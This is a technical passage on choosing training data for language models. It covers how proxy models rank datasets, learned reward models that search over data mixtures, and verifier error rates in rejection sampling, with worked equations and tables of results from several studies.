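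The DCLM reversal mentioned earlier comes from this study. The ordinary filter drops a document if more than 10% of its characters lie in repeated ten-word sequences. The stricter version lowers that limit to 3% and similarly lowers the limits for sequences of five to nine words. The ranking of the two datasets reversed between two learning rates, even though both rates were close to the best for the proxy and each result averaged three seeds. Wang and colleagues think the looser filter favors a lower learning rate.

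A second reversal shows that model size isn't the only problem. When one-billion-parameter models were trained on the six blends of web text at a learning rate of 0.003, the blend with 70% higher-scoring text looked best. After tuning, the blend with only 50% was best, with a loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70% blend's. The best and worst blends differed in loss by a little over 0.2, so choosing the 70% blend would have given up a substantial part of the possible gain.

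### Why the order flips

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss on a dataset, so that a step with learning rate η changes the model's weights by −ηg. A Taylor expansion approximates the validation loss near the current weights from its slope and curvature there. The step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, b, \qquad a = \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot g, \qquad b = g^{\top} H g$$

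The alignment a is large when changes that reduce the training loss also reduce the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and the curvature b measures how fast the benefit of moving along g runs out. With a low learning rate, η² is tiny and alignment decides which dataset is better. With a higher rate, curvature matters too. If dataset A has both more alignment and more curvature than dataset B, the order flips at

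$$\eta = \frac{2\,(a_A - a_B)}{b_A - b_B}$$

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A (a = 1, b = 8) | Fall in loss with B (a = 0.8, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Best rate for each | 0.063 | 0.080 |

In the last row, A lowers the loss more at a low learning rate, but B lowers it more after tuning. The order flips because the largest possible fall in loss in this one-step model is a²/(2b), which depends on curvature as well as alignment. The expansion therefore explains why an order can flip, but experiments are needed to show whether the order at a low rate is the right one.

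An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the focus on alignment. They added up the alignment over the first 2,000 training steps on each recipe. At low learning rates, the totals for a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 774-million-parameter target model correlated at more than 0.98. The proxy's totals also had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target model's results, even at high learning rates, where the correlation for the proxy's actual loss fell below 0.4.

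### Training the proxy with a very low learning rate

The proposed remedy is to train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ in pretraining. Proxies trained this way are poor language models, but developers only need them to rank datasets.

When the proxies were trained at standard learning rates, their rank correlation with the tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies, and it exceeded 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 proxy and the one-billion-parameter Pythia target. If a developer tunes the target on only the proxy's top few recipes, standard rates could lead to a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available, while very low rates consistently brought the loss closer to the best.

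Rankings also vary less between seeds at low learning rates, because chance has less effect when updates are small. They settle early, too. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, 3,000 of the planned 11,000 steps were enough for a correlation above 0.95. Stopping at 1,000 steps worked less well, apparently because the learning rate was still rising.

How low the learning rate must be depends on the candidate datasets. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two datasets. A rate that separates 23 distinct recipes may therefore be too high to separate hundreds of similar subsets. The rate also can't be too low, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away updates smaller than about 10⁻⁷ for weights near 1.

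They also prove a version of the result for random feature models. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer has random, fixed weights and only the second layer learns. If the network is wide enough, training is long enough and the learning rate is small enough, the dataset with the lower expected validation loss is also the one with the lower best achievable loss. The proof assumes that:

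- each input has exactly one correct output
- the training data cover the whole range of possible inputs
- an infinitely wide network could represent the correct function exactly
- tuning for validation loss eventually leads the network to fit that function.

Language violates the first assumption because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The proof also requires a minimum learning rate, which falls as training gets longer, so that the network has time to learn nearly everything it can from the data. Proxies trained at very low learning rates learn far less than that. The theorem therefore describes a different situation from the experiments, and the measured correlations are a better reason to use the remedy than the theorem is.

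Those correlations were measured only on target models with at most one billion parameters, each trained for one pass over its data. The study did not examine which proxy size or architecture works best, and it did not test fine-tuning, where models often repeat small datasets several times. The cluster study's proxy already uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but that is also its target model's peak learning rate, so its results provide little evidence about the remedy. If nobody intends to tune the target model for each dataset, a different dataset may be best.

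Nobody seems to have replied directly to Wang and colleagues, but *OptiSelect* (2026) partly contrasts with their findings. It compared ordinary training with training on selected data, using 124-million-parameter models and seven optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates). For every optimizer, the same learning rate was best in both cases. But it tested only four rates, so it could have missed a small shift like the one that reversed the DCLM result.

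### How often small runs pick the better dataset

The 80% figure in *DataDecide* comes from the 300 pairs of its 25 corpora. If proxy and target scores follow bell curves, picking the better of two datasets 80% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. By the breeder's equation, a developer who picks the top corpus would then get about 81% of the possible gain on average. The worst case is much less reassuring because, as Viola points out, pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of each mistake. A proxy that ranked the worst corpus first and the other 24 correctly would still order 276 of the 300 pairs correctly, or 92%.

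Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Their figure therefore measures how well rankings hold across model sizes, but not how tuning the settings could change them further. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection. Even with fixed settings, the corpora often changed rank as models grew, although noise made it hard to tell which changes were real.

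How well a proxy predicts the order also depends on the test. Proxies of almost any size could predict it on ARC-Easy's science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only proxies close to the target's size did better than a trivial level. A small model may also fail nearly every question on a hard test, which leaves no differences to rank. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried replacing accuracy with the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This raised the share of correct choices from a trivial level to about 80% on two programming tests but did not help on two mathematics tests.

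*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) took this idea further on the same 25 corpora. The researchers ran proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters on expert-written solutions and recorded statistics such as how often the next token was among the proxy's top guesses. Their best statistic ranked the corpora as well as ordinary test scores did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute. Some of the error in small runs therefore comes from how developers score the proxy, and a better scoring method can reduce it without a larger proxy.

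A proxy can be too small, however. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained proxies and one-billion-parameter target models on the same mixtures of web topics. The rank correlation between proxy and target results was above 0.89 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with one million. Transfer can also weaken as the target grows. In *AutoData* (2026), language models wrote selection recipes, which the researchers tested with a small proxy. The resulting data gave lower validation loss than four alternatives for target models with 8 to 20 layers. At 24 layers, its loss was about the same as the default data's, though it still did better on a set of downstream tests.

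All these studies concern pretraining on large corpora. Measured rewards for fine-tuning data usually come from comparing much smaller subsets after much shorter training, so their accuracy could be quite different.

### The larger proxy is not always better

In the cluster study, DQN made a better selection with the 600-million-parameter proxy than with the 125-million-parameter one in 8 of 12 configurations.

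| Dataset | Configurations where the 600M proxy did better | Average advantage of the 600M proxy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 2 of 4 | about 0 |
| GooglePlay | 3 of 4 | 2.2 points |
| MetaHate | 3 of 4 | 9.4 points |

Two equally good proxies would produce a result at least this favorable to the larger one about 19% of the time. The average on MetaHate also depends heavily on one configuration, in which the target model scored 67.0% with the larger proxy and 36.0% with the smaller. On a task with two labels, 36% is worse than chance, which suggests that the selected data had a very misleading mix of labels. Across all 12 configurations, the median advantage of the larger proxy is about 1.6 points.

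The results for PPO are also mixed. The table gives the target model's test accuracy in percent, with and without the warm start for PPO's critic.

| Dataset | No warm start, 600M | No warm start, 125M | Warm start, 600M | Warm start, 125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 54.2 | 53.7 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| GooglePlay | 62.3 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| MetaHate | 60.9 | 45.9 | 73.1 | 88.0 |

With the warm start on MetaHate, the smaller proxy's selection scores 14.9 points higher than the larger one's. The paper's main results table uses the smaller proxy's score, 88.0%. The table's warm-start figure for GooglePlay, 60.2%, also comes from the smaller proxy, but its MMLU figure comes from the larger one. In that table, the warm start lowers GooglePlay accuracy by 2.1 points, but with the larger proxy in both runs, it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points.

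These results do not show that the smaller proxy ranks MetaHate data more accurately. The label mix can change accuracy on that dataset by many points, and training each policy adds randomness. To compare the proxies directly, a developer would measure the same few dozen subsets with both, train the target model on each subset, and see which proxy's ranking better matches the target model's results. If training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one measurement with the larger proxy takes as much compute as about five with the smaller. The smaller proxy could then be the better choice if noise is the main problem, but not if bias is.

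### Why the learned reward model inherits the bias

A learned reward model learns from measured rewards, so it aims at the proxy's average score, m̄(S). If r̂(S) is its prediction, its error as an estimate of the target model's result is

$$\hat r(S) - v(S) = \big[\hat r(S) - \bar m(S)\big] + \big[\bar m(S) - v(S)\big]$$

Better fitting can shrink the first bracket toward zero. It can also remove much of the noise in single measurements, because the model combines evidence from many similar subsets. But the second bracket is the proxy's bias, which a perfectly fitted model reproduces exactly. For example, a reward model trained on many corpora measured at the lower learning rate in the DCLM experiment could learn to favor looser filtering.

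Testing the reward model on held-out subsets does not reveal the problem if their rewards were measured with the same proxy, because those measurements have the same bias. A high correlation on such a test shows only that the reward model predicts the proxy's measurements well.

*Olmix* may contain an example. Chen, Murray and colleagues predicted average loss on 52 tasks from the data mixture, using either one formula for the average or separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering. The separate formulas fitted held-out proxy results better, with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.87, and led to better mixtures for the 30-million-parameter proxies. For the one-billion-parameter target models, however, they led to a slightly higher loss than the single formula (0.777 compared with 0.774). The researchers attribute the lost advantage to imperfect transfer from proxy to target,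 though the difference is small enough to be chance. Using a separate formula for every task improved both the fit and the target's loss (0.765), so a better fit can still help, but only as far as the proxy and the target model agree.

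## Learned reward models that search for the best subset or mixture

A learned reward model scores a subset or mixture almost instantly, so a developer can measure the reward of a few hundred and use the model to search among many thousands. But a search for the highest prediction also finds the candidates that the model overrates most.

RegMix, a much-copied method for choosing pretraining mixtures, trains all its proxy models before it searches for the best mixture. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) describes its main experiment, in which RegMix trains a small proxy on each of 512 random mixtures of 17 text sources and fits a regression model that predicts validation loss from the proportions. It then predicts the loss of a large pool of simulated mixtures and trains the target model on the one with the lowest predicted loss. No proxy has trained on that mixture, so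 its predicted advantage could be real or could be an error in the regression.

### Measuring what the predictor recommends

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, spread the measurements over several rounds. They group web documents into 21 clusters by meaning, and a mixture is a set of sampling weights over the clusters. The search then works as follows:

1. Train proxies on a few random mixtures and record their scores.
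2. Fit a predictor to all the scores so far. CLIMB uses LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
3. Rank the unmeasured mixtures by predicted score, pick some at random from the top of the ranking, and measure them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then use the mixture that the last predictor ranks highest.

RegMix is the special case of CLIMB with one round. Diao and colleagues argue that one round wastes measurements, because most random mixtures are poor and don't need accurate predictions. Later rounds make the predictor more accurate among the promising mixtures. After training on 40 billion tokens, target models with 350 million and one billion parameters did better on CLIMB's mixture than on RegMix's.

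Measuring the recommended candidates also exposes the predictor's mistakes. In the shop example, the additive predictor gave phones and chargers 75%, the highest prediction of any pair. Suppose the engineers measure this pair before committing to it and get 66%. They then refit the points for the six clusters to all nine measurements. The formula still has no term for redundancy, so refitting can lower the pair's prediction only by taking points away from phones and chargers. With six adjustable numbers and nine measurements, a least-squares fit closes about two thirds of the gap between prediction and measurement on average, which would put the pair at about 69%. That is still too high, but the kitchen pairs should now rank higher, and the engineers have used one run to correct the mistake. However, every other pair that includes phones or chargers also loses points, even if its old prediction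 was right.

### CLIMB-Disc and the final choice

Jha and colleagues adapted this loop to select whole clusters and called the result CLIMB-Disc. The reward model is a small neural network that predicts the score of a complete set, not the gain from adding one cluster. In each of 50 rounds, the program draws 128 new sets at random, predicts their scores, measures the 32 with the highest predictions, and updates the network. In total, it measures 1,600 of the 6,400 sets it draws.

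Drawing sets at random limits how far a bad predictor can mislead the search. The 6,400 draws cover about 1% of the 635,376 possible sets of four clusters, so a badly overrated set has only a 1% chance of being drawn, but so does a very good one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 6,400 random sets should be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.8 for the best of all the sets. Even a perfect predictor could not close that gap, because it only ranks the sets that the program draws.

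Predictor error also affects the final choice. After the last round, CLIMB-Disc scores all the sets it has seen with the final network and picks the one with the highest prediction, rather than the one with the highest measured reward. This is reasonable because the top measured score out of 1,600 is likely to owe a lot to luck, and the network's predictions should be less noisy than single measurements. However, a set that did badly when measured can still win if the network doesn't fit its low score. If the sets CLIMB-Disc has "seen" include those it drew but never measured, it may pick one of those.

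Developers could combine the two kinds of evidence. For instance, they could take the ten sets with the highest predictions, measure each five times with new seeds, and keep the one with the best average. This would add only 50 runs to the 1,600.

CLIMB makes its final choice by prediction too, and its winner can come from anywhere in the space of mixtures.

### What CLIMB-Disc achieved

The table gives the target model's test accuracy in percent. Random search uses no learned reward model. The last row shows a variant that uses a generative model to propose sets.

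| Training data | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| Random search | 55.6 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| CLIMB-Disc | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |
| CLIMB-Disc with diffusion | 33.3 | 46.8 | 94.0 | 44.5 |

GooglePlay provides the best evidence that the learned reward model helps. CLIMB-Disc beats random search there by 9.1 points with the accuracy reward, and by 6.3 points with the validation-loss reward in the same configuration. The MetaHate score probably reflects the mix of labels more than better training data. On ANLI, CLIMB-Disc scores 0.4 points below a random subset, well within the test set's sampling error. On MMLU, it beats a random subset by 0.8 points but trails random search by 2.0. The learned reward model therefore brought no visible benefit on ANLI or MMLU, two of the four datasets, over keeping the best of several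 random sets.

One possible reason is that 1,600 measurements contain little information about how clusters interact. If the measured sets were random, each cluster would appear in about 100 of them, but each pair of clusters would appear together in only about five. The network could learn fairly well which clusters are good on average, but not which ones repeat or complement each other. Rewards also varied less between sets on ANLI than on the other datasets, so much of the variation the network learned from there may be noise.

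### Following the predictor's gradient

Since random draws rarely come close to the best sets, Jha and colleagues also tried generating better candidates. Their variant uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a plausible example. Here the examples are sets of clusters that earned high rewards earlier in the search. At each step t, the method also pushes the unfinished set s_t toward a higher predicted reward:

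$$\text{score}(s_t) = \text{score}_{\text{diffusion}}(s_t, t) + \gamma\, \nabla_{s_t}\, \hat r(s_t)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and γ sets how strongly the method moves in that direction. The method then adds random noise and rounds the result to a valid set with the right number of clusters.

This method searches more aggressively than ranking random draws, and it is riskier because it relies on the predictor's gradient, which describes how the prediction would change if a cluster were included slightly more. Every measured set either includes a cluster or leaves it out, so the measurements do not directly constrain the gradient. Following it can therefore lead to sets with high predicted values but ordinary true values.

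The results on ANLI and GooglePlay look like a case of this. On ANLI, the target model scored 33.3%, no better than guessing. On GooglePlay, it scored 46.8%, more than 11 points lower than with a random subset. But Jha and colleagues do not show that predictor error caused either result, and some of their other evidence suggests different causes.

On ANLI, DQN with the exploration bonus scored 35.3%, also close to guessing, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Failed training of the target model or an odd mix of labels could explain both scores. On GooglePlay, Jha and colleagues plotted the measured validation accuracy of the sets that the diffusion variant proposed, and it rose as the search went on. If the search had mainly exploited the predictor, the predictions would have risen without a matching rise in measured accuracy, so the failure probably came later. The final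 choice by predicted score may have picked a bad set, the proxy may have ranked the sets wrongly for the target model, or the target model's training may have failed.

The variant also scored 2.8 points higher than plain CLIMB-Disc on MMLU, so following the gradient is not always harmful. That gain is too large for test sampling to explain, but it comes from one run and could be due to the random seed.

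Testing directly whether the search exploits predictor error would take little extra work, because the loop already measures many of its proposals. Developers could record the predicted and measured reward of each one and repeat the search with several values of γ. If the search does exploit predictor error, the gap between the two rewards should widen as γ increases. Retraining the target model on the same selected set with new seeds would show whether a training failure caused the gap.

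### How many runs a predictor needs

The best predictor depends on how many measurements it can learn from. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds on mixtures of 24 web topics, using between 25 and 118 proxy runs. They checked each predictor against the results of ten mixtures that it had not learned from. With 25 runs, a power-law formula from an earlier method called BiMix fitted best. LightGBM, which both RegMix and CLIMB use, still needed more than 118 runs for a good fit. From 75 runs upward, the best was a log-linear formula, which predicts the loss on task i from the mixture p as

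$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

Here c_i is a constant for the task, and A_i contains one number for each topic. With 118 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the held-out results. Earlier papers used anywhere from a handful of runs to more than 500, which may explain why each reported a good fit for a different predictor.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of topics from 6 to 24. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of topics. For the log-linear formula, they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m topics, or 75 runs for 24 topics. CLIMB used 112 runs for its 21 clusters, well above the rule's minimum of 66, but the rule may give too few runs for LightGBM.

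Better predictions also led to better data. With 128 runs for each method, the log-linear formula produced the mixture with the lowest loss for a one-billion-parameter target model. The alternatives it beat included using the best measured mixture without a predictor. This is plausible because 128 runs cover only a sparse sample of the possible mixtures of 24 topics, so the best mixture is unlikely to be among those measured. Prediction may not be better than measurement for making the final choice when a search has already measured many good candidates.

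The choice of mixtures to measure also matters. When Chen and colleagues drew them around a poor initial guess, the target model's loss was 0.797, compared with 0.765 when they drew them around the topics' natural proportions. Measuring mixtures that nobody would use can also help a predictor learn what each topic contributes. Some mixtures would repeat a scarce topic too many times, so the researchers capped repetition at four. When they applied the cap only to the choice of the final mixture, the target's loss was 0.765. When they also left mixtures that exceeded the cap out of the measurements, the loss rose to 0.786, they think because the predictor saw too little of the space.

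Searching too hard did some harm even with the best predictor. The predicted loss under the log-linear formula has a single minimum, which an exact solver can find. But a target model trained on that mixture did not get the lowest loss. The best result came from minimizing

$$\hat f(p) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

with λ = 0.05. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions p₀. This mixture had a worse predicted loss than the exact minimum but a better real one. The winner's curse could explain this, and so could imperfect transfer from the 30-million-parameter proxies to the target. Chen and colleagues mention both, and the experiment does not separate them.

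### Choosing the measurements in advance

RegMix and CLIMB begin with random mixtures, but a developer can instead calculate which ones would be most informative. Mao and Du borrow a method from the design of experiments with recipes, such as finding how a food's taste depends on the proportions of its ingredients. Their predictor has one term for each text source and one for each pair:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} x_i x_j$$

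Here x_i is the share of source i and Y is the validation loss. If β_ij is negative, sources i and j together give a lower loss than their separate effects alone would give. With 17 sources there are 17 single terms and 136 pair terms, or 153 in all.

Suppose that every measurement has noise with variance σ². Let f(x) be the list of terms for mixture x, and let Z be the table of these terms for all the measured mixtures. The variance of the prediction for x is then

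$$\sigma^2\, f(x)^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} f(x)$$

This formula does not use the measured losses, so a developer can calculate the variance before training any proxies and choose the mixtures that minimize its average over the whole space. Statisticians call this an I-optimal design. In simulations that Mao and Du based on the RegMix data, such designs recovered the important parts of the ranking with about 25% fewer runs, which would mean roughly 130 fewer proxies in an experiment the size of RegMix's.

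The design reduces noise but not bias, so it cannot correct a formula that leaves out an important term. Mao and Du reduce this risk by choosing designs that work reasonably well with and without the pair terms. The design also optimizes average accuracy over all mixtures, while selection depends on accuracy near the best ones. It would therefore suit the first round of a loop like CLIMB, with later rounds concentrating on the most promising mixtures.

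They also analyzed the original RegMix measurements and found that interactions between sources matter. Several sources that looked weak on their own became useful when combined with others, especially web text.

### Modelling how domains interact

Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning. They define the utility u(S) of a subset as the relative reduction in held-out loss after training on it, and split it into contributions from single examples, pairs and larger groups:

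$$u(S) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} v_i}_{\text{single examples}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i<j;\ i,j \in S} \varphi_{ij}}_{\text{pairs}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon(S)}_{\text{larger groups}}$$

The value v_i is the utility of training on example i alone. The interaction φ_ij is the utility of a pair minus the values of its two members, so it is negative for near-copies and positive for examples that help more together than separately. The term ε(S) contains the remaining effects from groups of three or more examples. In about 100 sets of three examples, adding the pair terms reduced the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.004. This supports the formula for very small sets, but the neglected terms could add up to more in a set of 1,000 examples.

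Because measuring every interaction in a large pool is impossible, Zhang and colleagues propose a two-stage method, Mixture-then-Select. A learned predictor first sets the number of examples to take from each of eight domains, such as mathematics, code and dialogue. The method then fills each domain's quota with the examples that have the highest individual values.

Their theory includes a condition under which the first stage finds the best mixture. Let U(n) be the utility of the best subset with domain counts n, ĝ(n) its predicted value, and Δ the gap between the best mixture and the runner-up. The condition is

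$$|\hat g(n) - U(n)| < \Delta/2 \quad \text{for every possible } n$$

The prediction for the best mixture is then less than Δ/2 too low, and the prediction for any other mixture is less than Δ/2 too high, so the best mixture still has the highest prediction. This is stricter than the 2ε rule, which only guarantees a result close to the best.

This condition is nearly impossible to meet in practice. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide 1,000 examples among eight domains, and many of them differ by a single example, so Δ is probably tiny. Zhang and colleagues assume the condition holds and note that a good fit to the measured subsets does not prove it. A predictor that doesn't meet the condition may still find a mixture nearly as good as the best one.

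In the main experiment, they chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

| Selection | Utility |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.549 |
| RegMix's mixture | 0.657 |
| Equal number from each domain | 0.666 |
| Mixture-then-Select | 0.694 |

Every method except random selection ranks the examples within each domain by value. Taking equal shares from each domain with this ranking achieves about four fifths of the improvement over random selection, and the learned predictor adds the rest. The learned mixture from RegMix does slightly worse than equal shares.

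The predictor's contribution also depends on the number of examples selected. With 500 examples, Mixture-then-Select scored 0.065 below equal shares, a statistically significant difference. The two were about even with 2,500 examples. Mixture-then-Select led with 5,000 and 10,000, but in this comparison those leads could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 500 examples spread over eight domains leave too few in each for the domains to help one another, but this does not explain why the learned mixture did worse, because equal shares also spread the examples over eight domains. An unfamiliar subset size is also an unlikely cause, because the predictor was trained partly on subsets of exactly 500 examples.

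In another test, mixtures chosen with poor predictors scored well below equal shares. A closely related version of the method reached 0.693 when its predictor used both the domain shares and summary statistics of the examples' values, but only 0.604 with the shares alone and 0.630 with the values alone. Equal shares, which need no predictor for the mixture, reached 0.666. Zhang and colleagues propose a sensible but untested safeguard, which is to use the learned mixture only when its predicted gain over equal shares is larger than the uncertainty of the prediction, and to use equal shares otherwise.

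### Exploration bonuses and ensembles

A search can also use uncertainty to decide what to measure next. If μ(S) is the predicted reward of a candidate and σ(S) the uncertainty of that prediction, a common rule is to measure the candidate with the highest

$$\mu(S) + \kappa\, \sigma(S)$$

The second term is an exploration bonus, and κ sets its size. Suppose one subset has a prediction of 70% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 68% with an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 1, their scores are 71 and 72, so the search measures the second. The bonus makes the search more likely to measure a good subset whose prediction is too low.

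The bonus makes sense only if the chosen candidate will then be measured. It favors candidates whose predictions may be far too high, which at worst wastes a run. A developer making the final choice without another measurement should instead subtract the uncertainty from each prediction, which gives 69 for the first subset and 64 for the second.

*MixAtlas* (Wen, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to choose training data for models that process both images and text. Its predictor is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction mainly on similar mixtures that have already been tested and is less certain about mixtures further from them. The method then selects the mixture with the best measured score, so a mixture that the predictor overrates can win only if its measured score is also wrong.

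In the comparison with RegMix, each method got 50 runs of a 500-million-parameter proxy model to find the best mixture of five training tasks, such as captioning images and reading text in them. The table shows each 7-billion-parameter target model's average score on ten benchmarks.

| Target model | Equal shares | RegMix | MixAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 46.7 | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 52.5 | 54.3 |

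Wen and colleagues credit the uncertainty-aware search for the improvement, but RegMix also uses LightGBM instead of a Gaussian process and picks its final mixture by predicted instead of measured performance. The *Olmix* results suggest that 50 runs may be too few for LightGBM, although that study had 24 topics instead of five. Running the Gaussian process without the bonus would show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

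In a second experiment, on mixtures of ten kinds of image, MixAtlas reports a larger advantage over RegMix on Qwen2-7B, 47.2 compared with 40.1. These results need checking because the scores for MixAtlas's mixture on seven of the ten benchmarks differ by no more than a tenth of a point between the two target models, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Neural networks do not normally output an uncertainty estimate, so developers often train several from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions. Jha and colleagues tried this with CLIMB-Disc, adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation across the networks. On GooglePlay, the target model scored 55.5% with this method, 68.4% with a single network and 58.3% with a random subset. The search did not finish in time on the other three datasets, and the researchers call it impractical because it took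 more than five times as long as training on the full dataset. Ensembles in general may not be this slow, since fitting a few small networks should take little time compared with proxy runs.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. They learn from the same measurements and usually have the same design, so they can share a bias. If the proxy overrates a cluster, for example, all the networks learn to overrate it, and the spread between their predictions doesn't reveal the error.

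## Reward models and verifiers that filter individual examples

The learned reward models in the last section predicted the value of whole subsets or mixtures. Developers more often use models that grade one answer at a time, and they build training data with these models by *rejection sampling*. A language model writes several answers to each problem, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the ones that pass. Scoring an answer doesn't require a training run, so developers can filter very large numbers of answers. But fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate every wrong answer that passes.

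### How clean the kept answers are

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Let a be the share of candidates that are correct, f the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that pass) and g the false rejection rate (the share of correct answers that fail). The share of kept answers that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a(1-g)}{a(1-g) + (1-a)f}$$

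Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 300 are correct:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 150 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 5% | 50% | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| 20% | 10% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 20% | 50% | 150 | 140 | 52% |

False acceptances lower precision more than false rejections do here. Starting from the second row, raising the false rejection rate by 40 points lowers precision by 7 points, while raising the false acceptance rate by 15 points lowers it by 23.

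Real verifiers vary widely in their error rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule that compares final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 30% of the candidates were correct, all the answers the rule kept would be correct, compared with 52% of those the language model kept.

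Precision also depends on the model that writes the answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when that model is weaker. With the error rates in the table's second row, precision falls from 89% to 49% if only 5% of candidates are correct. On problems the model can't solve, extra attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, the chance that such a problem adds at least one wrong answer to the training data is 19% after four attempts and 81% after 32.

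A verifier's error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the model that generated the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. It accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 83% from a strong one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more plausible. Error rates measured on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for the next model.

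### What a wrong example costs

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how precision affects training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on human-written solutions to simple programming problems, plus 1,300 of the model's own solutions. They varied the share of the model's own solutions that passed every test, and kept the problems and the number of examples fixed. The table shows the gain in accuracy on 470 new problems, averaged over 23 training seeds.

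| Precision of the model's own solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. If this were also true on MATH-500, the language-model verifier would produce about half the gain of a perfect verifier from the same number of examples.

Zhou and colleagues then compared false acceptances with false rejections, using 48 attempts per problem and eight training seeds. Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong solutions lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of every problem's correct solutions lowered it by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.74 to a gain of 0.63. False rejections did little harm because the remaining correct solutions could still fill each problem's quota. A strict verifier does more damage when it rejects the only correct solution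 to a hard problem, because that problem then drops out of the training data. It also requires more attempts to collect the same number of examples.

Extra attempts were worthwhile only with a strict filter. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter kept only solutions that passed every test. It added 0.31 points, which could be chance, when the filter kept solutions that passed at least half the tests but not all.

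In a second experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video game projects. A lenient check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although only 73 of them started without errors. After one round of training on projects that passed the lenient check, 8.6% of the model's projects for new kinds of game started without errors, about the same as before training. One round of training on an equal number of projects that passed a strict check raised this share to 13.6%, and three rounds raised it to 42.2%.

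In both experiments, one mistake can make the whole answer fail. Filtering matters less in some other tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained models on records of an AI agent working at the command line. Dropping the failed attempts changed the score only from 56.0 to 56.4 on an easier set of tasks. On a harder set, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 with half as many records. The paper gives a spread of two to three points for each score, so even the larger gain is uncertain. A failed attempt at a long task may still contain many sensible steps, which would explain why keeping it does little harm.

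### Which scores to keep

A reward model gives each example a score rather than a pass or fail, so the developer must also choose a cutoff. Keeping the top-scoring half can work well. *ToolRM* (2025) describes a reward model for answers that call software tools and uses it to filter 16,000 training examples. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring half gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 61.0% for all the examples and 58.4% for a random half.

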